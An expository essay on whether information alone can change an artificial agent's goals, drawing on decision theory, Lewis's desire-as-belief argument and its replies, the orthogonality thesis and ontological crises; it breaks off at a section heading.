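# Whether Information Alone Can Change the Goals of an Artificial Agent

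## What it would mean for information to change a goal

An artificial agent, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that books flights, takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents learn, and what they learn changes what they do. A delivery robot that finds a bridge closed takes another road, but it is still trying to get the parcel to the same door. People sometimes learn something that changes what they want. It is a question for philosophy and decision theory, as much as for computer science, whether information alone can change a machine's goal in this way, with nobody rewarding the machine, giving it orders or rewriting the goal. People who build agents normally want them to keep learning and to keep their goals, and it is not obvious that an agent can always do both.

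### Wanting, in numbers

The basic notion is preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparison of two things, as in "agent A prefers X to Y." A utility function represents a whole set of such comparisons by giving every possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number.

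The numbers become useful when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and being rejected has a utility of −10, and not applying has a utility of 0. The applicant thinks the chance of acceptance is 40 per cent. The expected utility of applying is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than the utility of not applying, so the applicant should apply.

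Now suppose the applicant reads that the university has cut its places, and lowers the estimate to 30 per cent. The same sum gives 6 minus 7, or −1, so staying at home is now the better choice, as it is whenever the chance of a place is below one in three. The applicant's preference has reversed, but the utilities of 20, −10 and 0 have not changed. In this framework, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, a preference between actions can reverse because the agent's probabilities change or because its utilities change, and only a change in utilities looks like a change of goal.

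### Which preferences rest on which

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the same point with two lottery tickets. Someone offers you either one, and you don't care which you get. Then you learn that the ticket on the left is the winning one, and now you strongly prefer it. Your preference between the tickets has changed, but you wanted to win all along.

The preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference because it rests on a more fundamental one (winning over losing) together with a belief (the left ticket wins). A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference together with beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish two senses of "rest on". The first, which they call grounding, concerns how the mind is put together. The wish to win and the belief about the ticket fix the preference for the ticket without having to cause it as a separate event. The second is justification.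 People can give a reason for preferring the left ticket, but if they are asked for further reasons, they eventually reach a point where they just like one thing more than another. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that in a mind that works properly, the order of grounding matches the order of justification.

Agents who behave alike can differ in which preference is fundamental. In another of their examples, two believers both give to the poor and think that God commands the good. The first wants to do good and therefore wants to obey God, while the second wants to obey God and therefore wants to do good. If both came to think that God's commands had nothing to do with goodness, the first would lose a reason to obey God and the second a reason to be charitable. Nobody could have predicted from their past conduct alone how this information would change each of them.

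The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that fundamental preferences exist, and points out that even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on another, the chain would have to be infinite or circular. Neither a finite brain nor a computer can store an infinite chain, and a circular chain would be as flawed as a circular argument. The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but it shows only that the chain stops somewhere. It leaves open whether a particular agent has a few simple fundamental preferences, such as a goal written in a single line of code, or many scattered ones.

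### Two kinds of transformation

Much of the recent philosophical interest in changed preferences comes from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which distinguishes two kinds of transformation. An epistemic transformation is a gain in knowledge that only the experience itself can give. The standard example is tasting durian. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes one description of the fruit, "It smells like dead rats", and notes that no such testimony will teach you what it is like or how you will value it. A personal transformation is a change in core preferences, values or goals. The usual example is becoming a parent. Someone who put career ahead of family may find a year later that the order has reversed.

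According to Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, once a person knows what an experience is like, they can represent it and explore it in imagination, and what they discover can change what they care about. A transformative experience in her strict sense involves both the epistemic change and the personal one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a first taste of vegemite or a first sight of colour probably changes only what a person knows, and a personal transformation may occur alongside an epistemic one without resulting from it. Strohmaier and Messerli are not certain what Paul means by "core preferences", but believe that at least some of them will be fundamental in the sense Strohmaier and Messerli use.

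Most of the dispute over Paul's work, surveyed in Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024), is about whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience beforehand. Paul's critics argue, for instance, that people can learn enough from parents' testimony to decide, or that they can imagine parenthood better than she allows. These arguments have little bearing on whether the change happens.

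Personal transformation applies fairly easily to machines, because it requires only that the machine have preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a functionalist view on which preferences are whatever plays a certain causal part in producing behaviour. On that view, machines can have preferences, as people and animals can, and they need some inner state to do so but do not need to feel anything. Many economists, however, have used "preference" only as shorthand for patterns of choice. In that sense of the word, the question is just whether one pattern of choices has replaced another, and the robot at the closed bridge is hard to distinguish from one that has lost interest in the parcel until the robot faces further choices.

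Epistemic transformation is harder to transfer to a computer, because Paul defined it by what an experience is like for the one who has it, and there is no agreement that computers experience anything. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, by Ongchoco, Davis, Paul and colleagues (2024), offers a substitute definition that a simulated agent can satisfy. The agent sees only part of its world, assigns probabilities to the rest, and has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on its current beliefs. The paper treats a new kind of experience as a new kind of observation and tests whether the agent's old policy helps it learn the new one. It compares this agent with a twin whose old policy has been scrambled, so that the twin starts with the same amount of stored material but can't use any of it.

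The researchers borrowed the setting from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about a two-dimensional world. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and has to work out which of four shapes is there. When the researchers enlarged the flat grid, the old policy gave the agent a head start. When they gave the agent three-dimensional vision instead, the old policy helped no more than the scrambled one, and the agent was in effect learning from scratch. Its behaviour also changed more with the move to three dimensions. The average distance between the old and new policies, weighted towards the places the agent visited most, was 0.024, compared with 0.004 for the larger grid.

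The paper presents only two case studies and does not claim to give necessary or sufficient conditions for epistemic transformation. But in its example, the agent had to relearn nearly everything about how to act while its task, identifying the object, stayed the same. A large change in a machine's knowledge and behavior therefore does not prove that its goal has changed. The term "value function" can also mislead. In this kind of model, a value function rates actions in light of the agent's current beliefs, so it records derived preferences. A change in an agent's value function may therefore be only a change in derived preferences, as in the lottery ticket example.

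### What counts as information alone

"Information alone" means observations or text that report how things are, with no reward, instruction, demonstration or direct edit of the goal. Without these exclusions, the answer would trivially be yes, because a programmer can replace a machine's goal directly. Real inputs do not come sorted into these categories, so several common ones need to be classified.

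A reward signal falls outside the definition. Ongchoco and colleagues use a model that rightly keeps rewards and observations as separate components. An observation is evidence about what the world is like, while a reward sets what the agent has to maximise or, in a system under training, drives the adjustments to its behaviour. The same number can be either a reward or an observation. If an agent reads in a log file that another robot scored 5 points for stacking a crate, and nothing adjusts the agent as a result, the score is an observation for that agent.

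For a similar reason, orders do not count as information. An order such as "Shut the valve" does not describe anything, whereas "The engineer wants the valve shut" describes what the engineer wants. An agent that already prefers to do what the engineer wants will respond to that description by forming a derived preference for shutting the valve. An agent with no such preference only learns something about the engineer.

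An argument may be partly information. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gives a usable way to separate the information from the rest. In its set-up, one model tries to change another's opinion about how to respond to a moral problem. One set of instructions confines the persuader to facts, data and research. Another tells it to appeal to values, for example by working out what the other model already cares about and presenting the conclusion as consistent with it. Persuasion under the first set is information alone, as long as the persuader follows the instructions. Persuasion under the second is mixed, because a statement like "this policy would protect the children you say you care about" contains a factual claim. The strict definition admits that claim but excludes any plea to care more about children. Reports about the listener's own preferences also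 count as information. Someone who notices that he prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe may start preferring Melville to Goethe to stay consistent, without anyone urging him to.

A demonstration does not count as information alone if the agent has a mechanism that copies what it sees or that takes the demonstrator's behaviour as the standard to meet. For a system with no such mechanism, footage of a person stacking crates is an observation like any other.

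The clearest case of information alone is a factual document that an agent reads once, when it has to act. The most awkward case is the same document used as training data. Its content is the same, and nobody has set out to change a goal. But training a language model on a text means adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the text better, and those adjustments may affect more than the model's beliefs about the text's subject. Prediction training also, in a sense, treats any text as a sample to imitate. It seems best to count a training document as information alone if its content is purely factual, and to exclude it if it consists of examples of answers or conduct to follow. Even when the document counts, training is an unusual way for information to reach an agent.

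### Evidence and cause

Information can change an agent's preferences in two ways. It acts as evidence when it changes preferences only by changing the beliefs from which they derive. The university's cut in places and the news about the lottery ticket both acted as evidence. Information acts as a cause when it changes a fundamental preference without giving the agent a reason, based on its old preferences, to adopt the new one.

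Strohmaier and Messerli give an example of the second possibility. A sociable person who loves parties receives a letter saying that someone they loved has died. The letter is traumatising, and the person loses the taste for company. Nothing in the letter is a reason to think worse of parties, and the person had not been going to them for the sake of some further end that the death has put out of reach. Strohmaier and Messerli write that the letter "changes who they are and does not just teach them new facts". Yet the letter is purely factual, and it would have had no effect on someone who could not read it. The person had to understand the news to acquire the new preference, but the news did not justify that preference.

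From this they conclude that a change brought about by information need not be a derived change. A change is derived only if the information works through the relations of grounding or justification that tie preferences to beliefs, so it is not enough to show that the agent learned something and then wanted something else.

A small change to the example reverses the conclusion. If the person went to parties only because the loved one would be there, the letter removes the reason for going, and the preference for staying home is a derived one. In both cases, an observer would see the person get the same letter and stay home. Telling the cases apart takes a further test, such as what the person would do if the news turned out to be false, and even that may not settle it.

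*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related distinction about the people whom an AI system assists. Preferences that change through learning or reasoning become in some sense better informed, whereas those that undergo what the paper calls genuine value change, through drift or transformation for instance, do not. The letter shows that we must apply this distinction carefully, because the reader knows more about the world afterwards, but the dislike of parties is no better informed as a result.

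Strohmaier and Messerli's notion of a fundamental preference leaves open whether information can change a goal, because a preference can be fundamental, in that no other preference supports it, and still be fragile. This makes it more useful than the economist Ken Binmore's notion of intrinsic preference, which, as Bradley reads it, covers only preferences that nothing the agent could learn would change. If only those counted as goals, the definition would rule out information ever changing one, and there would be nothing to investigate.

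The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker raised a more serious challenge in 1977. They argued that tastes do not change, and that apparent changes reflect differences in circumstances such as prices, income and information. On this view, people who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s had always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads had stopped providing it. Heroin addicts have a constant demand for "euphoria", but each dose makes the next unit of it more expensive to produce. One could explain the letter the same way. The person still wants enjoyment as much as before, but has discovered that a party provides very little of it during grief. If we describe outcomes finely enough, it seems we could explain any change of goal as a change of belief.

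Any apparent change of taste could probably be explained as a change in beliefs, but the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List object that the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about far more possibilities than any real mind plausibly holds. Bradley adds that the beliefs one has to invent to keep tastes constant may be just as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where people's preferences are stored, so it would be surprising if it always left those preferences unchanged.

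Of these arguments, the last transfers best to machines, and for some machines it is stronger than it is for people. If a programmer has written the utility function as a separate piece of code, anyone can check whether it has changed after the agent reads the news. Where goals and knowledge share the same storage, no such check is available, and a follower of Stigler and Becker could go on attributing the agent's behavior to hidden constant tastes.

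The effect of information on a goal depends greatly on how the agent holds that goal, and five kinds of agent differ in this respect. An agent with a fixed utility function keeps its goal separate from its beliefs, and its rule for updating beliefs does not change the goal. An agent whose goal refers to objects in its model of the world may learn that no such objects exist. A value learner is uncertain which utility function it should serve and treats observations as evidence about it, so information is supposed to change what it pursues. A trained neural network stores whatever goals it has in the same parameters as its knowledge, with no identifiable boundary between them. A language model can take its goal from its context, the text it receives when it answers, where the goal and new information both appear as text.

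## Why evidence cannot alter a fixed utility function

The simplest of these designs is the agent with a fixed utility function, and evidence cannot change its goal if three premises hold. First, the utility function covers every outcome the agent can conceive of, so no discovery presents it with an outcome without a utility. Second, the agent stores the function separately from its beliefs. Third, when evidence arrives, the agent's updating rule changes only its probabilities. Given these premises, the agent has the same utility function after any evidence as it had before. The conclusion follows trivially, so anyone who doubts it has to dispute a premise.

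Economists usually take this conclusion for granted. According to *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010), the standard theory of rational choice assumes that an agent never changes its preferences over fully specified outcomes, and that learning can change only its preferences over actions. The theory treats the preferences over outcomes as an inexplicable part of who the agent is.

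### The argument in symbols

Decision theorists call a complete description of how things might turn out a possible world. Write w for a world, U(w) for its utility, and P(w|a) for its probability if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(w|a) U(w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Now the agent learns some evidence E. Under conditioning, the standard rule for learning, it discards every world in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add up to 1 again. The expected utility becomes

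EU_E(a) = Σ P(w|a, E) U(w).

The evidence E changes the probabilities but not the utility U(w). In *Supposition and Choice*, the philosopher John Collins calls this kind of change in expected value doxastic, meaning that it comes from a change in belief.

Suppose a planning program decides where a mining company will drill, and the company can afford only one hole, at mine A or mine B. The program's utility function gives 100 to striking ore and 0 to a dry hole. It estimates the chance of ore at 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, so drilling has an expected utility of 70 at A and 40 at B. Then a survey of A finds no sign of ore. Such surveys miss the ore at 4 per cent of sites that have it, and correctly find none at 84 per cent of sites that don't. Before the survey, the chance that A had ore and the survey would miss it was 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, and the chance that A had no ore and the survey would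 find none was 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.252. The chance of ore at A is therefore now 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.252) = 0.1. This lowers the expected utility of drilling at A to 10, so the program switches to B, but it still assigns 100 to ore and 0 to a dry hole.

### Preferences the agent already had

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of this theory in which any proposition can have a desirability, and not only a whole world. The desirability of "the company drills at A" is the average utility of the worlds in which the company drills there, weighted by how probable each of them is if it does. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Wolfgang Schwarz works out what happens to these averages when an agent learns E and the utilities of worlds stay fixed. The worlds in which E is false have gone, so the new average for a proposition X runs over the worlds in which X and E are both true:

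U_E(X) = U(E ∩ X).

Only the old function appears on the right-hand side. Before the survey, "drill at A" had a desirability of 70, but "drill at A and the survey comes back blank" had a desirability of 10, and "drill at B and the survey comes back blank" had 40. So the program already preferred B if the survey came back blank. Learning that the survey was blank made this preference unconditional. An agent that learns this way never ends up with a preference it did not already hold conditionally, which is a stronger result than U staying the same.

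How an agent's desirabilities change when it learns something depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, with utilities of +1 and −1, and the agent learns that it is in the bad one. If the utilities of worlds stay fixed, the desirability of being in that world is −1. But Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology (a statement true in every world, such as "it will rain or it won't") at zero, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. On that convention, the desirability of the bad world becomes 0 once the agent is certain of it, because it is no longer news. Schwarz argues that the two answers differ only in scale, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Someone who reads these numbers off a machine could therefore see them all shift after a piece of news, even though the machine still ranks the worlds in the same order.

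### Where the premises can fail

Real agents may not have a utility for every outcome. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that anyone choosing a film from a streaming service has a ranking of the whole catalogue, and they count settling on a ranking as a change of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences adds that some gaps can be filled in several ways, and the agent's existing preferences don't determine which. An agent with such gaps could acquire a new fundamental preference when it first learns that an outcome is possible.

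A programmer can fill the gaps in a utility function with a default, such as "anything not on this list is worth 0". That satisfies the premise, but the agent will then be indifferent to every harm that nobody thought to list, which the programmer may not want. A default does not help an agent whose goal refers to objects that turn out not to exist. Such an agent can describe the new situation but has no way to apply its utility function to it.

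Trained neural networks do not store goals separately from beliefs, and neither do language models that take their goals from their context. These language models also have no separate rule that updates only probabilities.

A value learner does not satisfy the premise that learning leaves an agent's operative utility function unchanged. But one can also describe it as having a fixed higher-level goal, to serve the right utility function whatever that is, and under that description all three premises may still hold.

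People may break the updating premise for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about values. In Dietrich and List's model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning roughly that the agent attends to them when forming its preferences. Their example is a choice among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. When only sweetness is salient, the agent is indifferent between a sweet healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one. When health becomes salient as well, the agent prefers the healthy one, even though it already knew which cake was healthy.

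Dietrich and List mention someone who starts judging food by its healthiness only after suffering from gallstones. An article about gallstones could presumably have the same effect on an attentive reader without changing the reader's beliefs about any particular cake. In their model the change is not arbitrary, because the agent's preferences derive from a stable ranking of combinations of properties. But the agent's preferences over fully described outcomes have still changed, and conditioning on evidence cannot change those preferences.

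### Whether any machine fits the description

A simple chess program comes close to satisfying the premises. It assigns a number to each of three final outcomes (win, draw and loss), and these numbers sit in their own line of code. When the program searches more deeply, it revises its estimate of a position, not the value of winning. But it satisfies the premises largely because it can represent so few outcomes, and nothing it could learn about the board would add a fourth.

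The idea of a fixed utility function is harder to apply to the mining program. The program cannot list every possible world with its value, so it stores a rule, perhaps "count the tonnes of ore delivered", which relies on a component that recognises ore. If that component learns, the same line of code will give a different number to the same heap of rock. A programmer who inspects the code can find it untouched and miss the change. Freezing the component prevents this but also preserves its mistakes. Whether the company has separated the goal from the beliefs depends on whether the component counts as part of the goal.

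Reading a file can also change a machine's goal by physically corrupting its memory. A malformed survey file might overflow the space allocated to it and overwrite the number that the program assigns to ore. The content of the survey would play no part in this change, since meaningless bytes of the right length and pattern would do the same damage. The bereaved reader of the letter, by contrast, had to understand the news. The corrupted file therefore counts as a direct edit of the goal, not a case of information alone. An agent with access to its own code might also rewrite its utility function, but that would be an action it chose, not a belief update.

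Small, closed programs can satisfy all three premises, but a machine dealing with the open world probably does not satisfy them exactly. For such a machine, the argument is better read as a standard for what engineers would have to keep fixed to prevent learning from changing the goal.

### Becoming convinced that the goal is bad

A more interesting objection applies even to a machine with perfect memory and cleanly divided code. Suppose the mining program reads a lot of moral philosophy and environmental science and concludes, with high confidence, that mining is wrong. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would then stop wanting to mine. If so, an agent could acquire a new goal through reasoning, and the premise that learning changes only probabilities would be false for any agent intelligent enough to think about ethics.

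David Hume held that reason cannot change our goals, writing that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". The philosopher David Lewis defended a modern form of this view in two papers, published in 1988 and 1996 and later reprinted in a collection. In the second, *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999), he takes "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief and "passions" to mean desires of every kind, including calm ones. On his reading, our actions serve our values according to our degrees of belief, which is what the expected-utility formula expresses.

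In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) argues that reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is a desire. The mining program wants ore and believes it is more likely to find it at B, so it comes to want to drill there. Without the desire for ore, the belief about B would not have led it to want anything.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999) describes a case that appears to favor the opponents. A philosophy department is choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. Your belief about what is good seems to have overridden all your desires.

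Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like the wish to have a friend for a colleague, and others are cold, like the wish to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people too. Likewise, a machine that gave up mining after reading ethics might have had a cold preference for doing good from the start. This reply is plausible for hiring committees, but it is a little too convenient as a general defence, since one can always assume another cold desire. Stigler and Becker's approach has the same weakness, because they assume a constant taste behind every change of behaviour.

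Another argument for Hume's side concerns "direction of fit". PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* explains that a belief functions to represent the world accurately, while a desire functions to make the world fit it. Michael Smith turned this metaphor into a claim that beliefs and desires respond to contrary evidence in opposite ways. If you believe there is ore in the truck and see that the truck is empty, the belief tends to disappear. But if you want ore in the truck, the desire tends to persist when you see that it is empty, and leads you to fill it.

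This describes the mining program well. It is less persuasive as a proof that no belief could motivate, because a single mental state might act as both a belief and a desire. Some philosophers think such states exist and call them "besires". Someone's conviction that cruelty is wrong might respond to argument as a belief does and also restrain them as a desire does. The difference between the two directions of fit rules this out only if one assumes that every mental state has just one of them.

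In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the general idea to artificial agents. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easier to accept, because an agent that gets better at finding ore does not thereby gain a reason to prefer something else.

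Bostrom took care to make the orthogonality thesis independent of Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate. He pointed out that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. But the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether an agent will keep the goal it starts with. A very intelligent machine with the goal of mining could exist and still lose that goal after learning something new. Ruling that out requires either the argument from the three premises or Hume's view.

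Those who reject Hume's picture hold that some value judgements motivate by themselves. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe a family of such views, called internalist. On the strongest, nobody can believe that something is good without wanting it. On a more cautious version, a rational agent who believes that something is good will want it. The cautious version is the one that threatens the argument about machines. It allows for weak-willed people and badly built programs, but implies that a machine would be irrational if it kept pursuing a goal it believed to be bad.

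### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis tried to show that this connection between belief and desire cannot hold in a rational agent. He began by stating it as an equation. For any proposition A, let Å (Lewis pronounced it "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that a rational agent wants A exactly as much as it believes that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good) = P(Å).

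V is desirability in Jeffrey's sense, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the equation held, evidence about what is good would directly determine how much the agent wanted things.

Lewis's original 1988 proof used a form of learning in which evidence changes the probabilities without making anything certain. As Hájek and Pettit summarise it, the probability of Å then changes as a linear function of the shift in probabilities, while the desirability of A changes as one linear function divided by another. The two can be equal before the shift and differ afterwards. Lewis later called this proof needlessly complicated and gave a simpler one, which small numbers can illustrate.

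Let A be "the old mine closes" and Å be "closing the mine would be good", each with a probability of 1/2 and independent of the other. The four possible cases each have a probability of 1/4: the mine closes and closing is good, it closes and closing is not good, it stays open although closing would be good, and it stays open and closing would not be good. If the first case has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0, the desirability of closing is 1/2, the average over the two cases in which the mine closes. The agent also believes to degree 1/2 that closing is good, so the equation holds.

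Now a reliable source tells the agent that the mine will close, that closing it would be good, or both. This eliminates the case in which the mine stays open and closing would not be good. The other three cases now have a probability of 1/3 each. Closing is good in two of them, so the agent's belief that closing is good rises to 2/3. But the desirability of closing is still an average over the two cases in which the mine closes. Those cases remain equally likely, so the average stays at 1/2, and the equation no longer holds after the agent has learned one ordinary piece of information.

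This happens because the news ruled out a case in which the mine stayed open. That changed the agent's belief that closing is good, which covers all the cases, but not the desirability of closing, which depends only on cases where the mine closes. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses a different message, that the two propositions are not both true. With the same starting numbers, the agent's belief that closing is good would fall to 1/3 and the desirability of closing would fall to 0.

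Lewis's general argument assumes invariance, the premise that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If desire as belief holds before and after the agent learns A, invariance implies that P(Å) = P(Å|A), so A and its goodness must be probabilistically independent. The two messages about the mine show how easily learning destroys that independence. Only trivial agents avoid this problem, such as those already certain about everything at issue. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, reaches a similar negative result, which its title states.

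### Replies to Lewis

In *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), Huw Price answered Lewis by changing the equation. In his version, an agent should want A to the degree that it believes A is good, supposing A is true, so V(A) = P(Å|A). This equation holds in both examples. Both sides are 1/2 after the message that at least one proposition is true, and 0 after the message that they are not both true. Lewis derives the same equation in his 1996 argument and reaches a contradiction only when he combines it with the independence of A and Å.

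Price's equation seems the natural repair, but an agent that obeys it still has a fixed utility function. If the description of a single world settles everything, including what is good, the probability that the world is good given that it is the actual one can only be 1 or 0, whatever the agent believes. The agent's utility function therefore assigns 1 to good worlds and 0 to the rest. The agent may learn that mining is bad and give it up, but that change derives from a fundamental preference for the good that it had all along.

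Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's result in another way. In Lewis's thesis, "A is good" expresses the same proposition, Å, for every agent and every state of belief. Hájek and Pettit let its content depend on the agent's current beliefs and desires, much as the content of "I am hungry" depends on who is speaking. On a view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, for example, "closing the mine is good" means "I approve of closing the mine". When the agent learns something, "A is good" may then express a different proposition, and Lewis's proof no longer applies because it assumes that Å stays the same.

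Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it succeeded too easily, since such a proposition would have nothing to do with objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply still succeeds, however easily. They also admit that it faces a familiar difficulty. If "good" means "approved of by me", two people who seem to disagree about the mine are each reporting their own attitude, and both reports may be true.

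Subjectivism seems to get the order of events wrong for a machine. If "mining is bad" means "I disapprove of mining", the program can't correctly come to believe it until it already disapproves, so something other than the belief must have changed its goal. Hájek and Pettit offer a better candidate, the word "right", which might mean "produces the most good, as far as this agent can expect". Evidence can change a belief about what is right in that sense, but it does so because the agent already has a standard of goodness and the evidence helps it work out which action best meets that standard.

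Bradley and List's reply is the most relevant to whether information alone can change an agent's goals. They describe each possible world as a pair consisting of a factual state (everything that physically happens) and an evaluative state (everything about what is good). They suppose that the agent treats the two as independent, so that a world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two states. If Å (the proposition that A is good) is purely evaluative whenever A is purely factual, desire as belief and invariance are both true and remain true however many plain facts the agent learns. This result does not cover Lewis's troublesome messages, because each of them mixes a fact with a value.

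This saves the thesis, and it also means that learning a plain fact never changes the agent's beliefs about pure questions of value, because the two halves of each world are independent. People do revise their moral opinions when they learn facts, and someone who discovers that fish feel pain may well turn against fishing. But "fishing is good" is not a purely evaluative proposition, since it depends partly on facts such as whether fish feel pain. The discovery doesn't change the person's view of a fully described world in which people fish and the fish feel pain. Bradley and List think the least objectionable form of desire as belief applies only to such complete factual descriptions. Plain information would then change only derived preferences, as in the original argument about the fixed utility function.

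Bradley and List would give up invariance where facts and values are correlated in an agent's mind. Their example is an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump, and who prefers worlds in which the standard of athletic excellence favours jumpers. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may instead prefer worlds in which it favours sprinters. Learning a plain fact has then changed her ranking of standards. But the obvious explanation is that she still wants what she wanted before, which is to come out well by whichever standard applies.

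### The dispute over invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reject invariance altogether. In Jeffrey's theory, as a proposition approaches certainty, its desirability approaches that of a tautology. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news, though learning that you won't would be terrible. They argue that a proposition cannot keep its old desirability after the agent learns it, and that Lewis's proof therefore starts from a false premise.

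Schwarz's point about scales somewhat weakens this criticism. Invariance fails when the zero of the scale moves with each piece of news, but holds when the utilities of worlds stay fixed. Later in the same paper, Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the simple desire-as-belief thesis fixes both ends of the scale, with certainly bad propositions at 0 and certainly good ones at 1. So a defender of the thesis can't easily appeal to a moving zero.

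Their further objection is more troublesome for Lewis. He assumed that a complete description of a world includes how good that world is, and such a description would have to refer to itself. They reject self-referring descriptions and point out that the desire-as-belief thesis can be stated without them. The objection also applies to the 0 or 1 that Price's equation gives to each complete world.

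In any case, Bradley and Stefánsson give their own counterexample to the simple thesis. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so the thesis makes the desirability of saving her nearly 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so its desirability should be nearly 2, but the thesis equates desirability with a probability, which cannot exceed 1. To keep the thesis, you would have to be at most 50 per cent sure that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water, the limit would be one in six for each. The thesis fails because a belief that something is good does not specify how good it is.

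In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed that a rational agent wants a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that closing the mine is good to degree 5 and a 20 per cent chance that it is bad to degree 10. The expected goodness is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should want the closure to degree 2. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this proposal. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is consistent with Jeffrey's theory, provided the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. This is close to the condition Hájek and Pettit required.

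Some of the dispute is still open. Byrne and Hájek argued in 1997 that the thesis survives if one defines desire by what an act would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of Lewis's argument still apply to some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation that avoids them is objectionable for other reasons. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, goes further than most critics, arguing that Lewis's proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

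### What a builder could still do

A belief about value could still change what a machine wants if a programmer added a line of code that, after each piece of news, reset the desirability of every proposition to the probability that the proposition is good. The machine would run. After the message that the mine will close or closing would be good, it would set the desirability of closing at 2/3. But it would still regard the two ways in which the mine could close as equally likely, with values of 1 and 0. It would therefore value closing at more than their average of 1/2, which is incoherent. Lewis's argument shows that the simple equation leads to this incoherence, but it doesn't rule out a machine or a person that is incoherent in this way.

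Bradley and Stefánsson make a related point about people. They interpret the desire-as-belief thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, because ordinary weakness of will would refute it as a claim about everyone. Many followers of Hume could accept this version, since they can deny that a belief must bring a desire with it and still say that a rational agent would have both.

How the mining program responds to learning about ethics depends largely on the utility function its builders gave it. If that function counts only ore, the program can read all of ethics, conclude that mining is wrong and keep drilling, because the conclusion changes its beliefs but not its utility function. It might use the conclusion to predict which people will object. If the builders gave it a preference for whatever is good, the same reading could make it close the mine, but they would first have had to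 decide what the program should treat as evidence of goodness.

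## When learning removes the terms in which a goal was stated

An agent that wants ore needs a model of the world that includes ore. If it later adopts a better model without that category, its utility function still assigns a value to ore, but no state of the new model counts as containing ore or lacking it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology, in his sense, is the set of objects and states its model uses to describe the world. Because the old utility function assigns no value to the new model's states, the agent can't rank its options until it finds a way to translate the function into the new ontology.

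De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. Then the agent switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model, which may not refer to them at all. The agent now predicts the region's behavior better, but it has no rule for calculating the utility of what it predicts.

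A crisis like this can happen without any new physics. *Ontology identification*, an article on the website Arbital, points out that a realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and that alone could remove the terms in which a goal about diamonds was stated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats ontological crises as part of a wider problem, which is that models at different levels of detail do not match perfectly and may contradict each other.

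### An agent that never translates its goal

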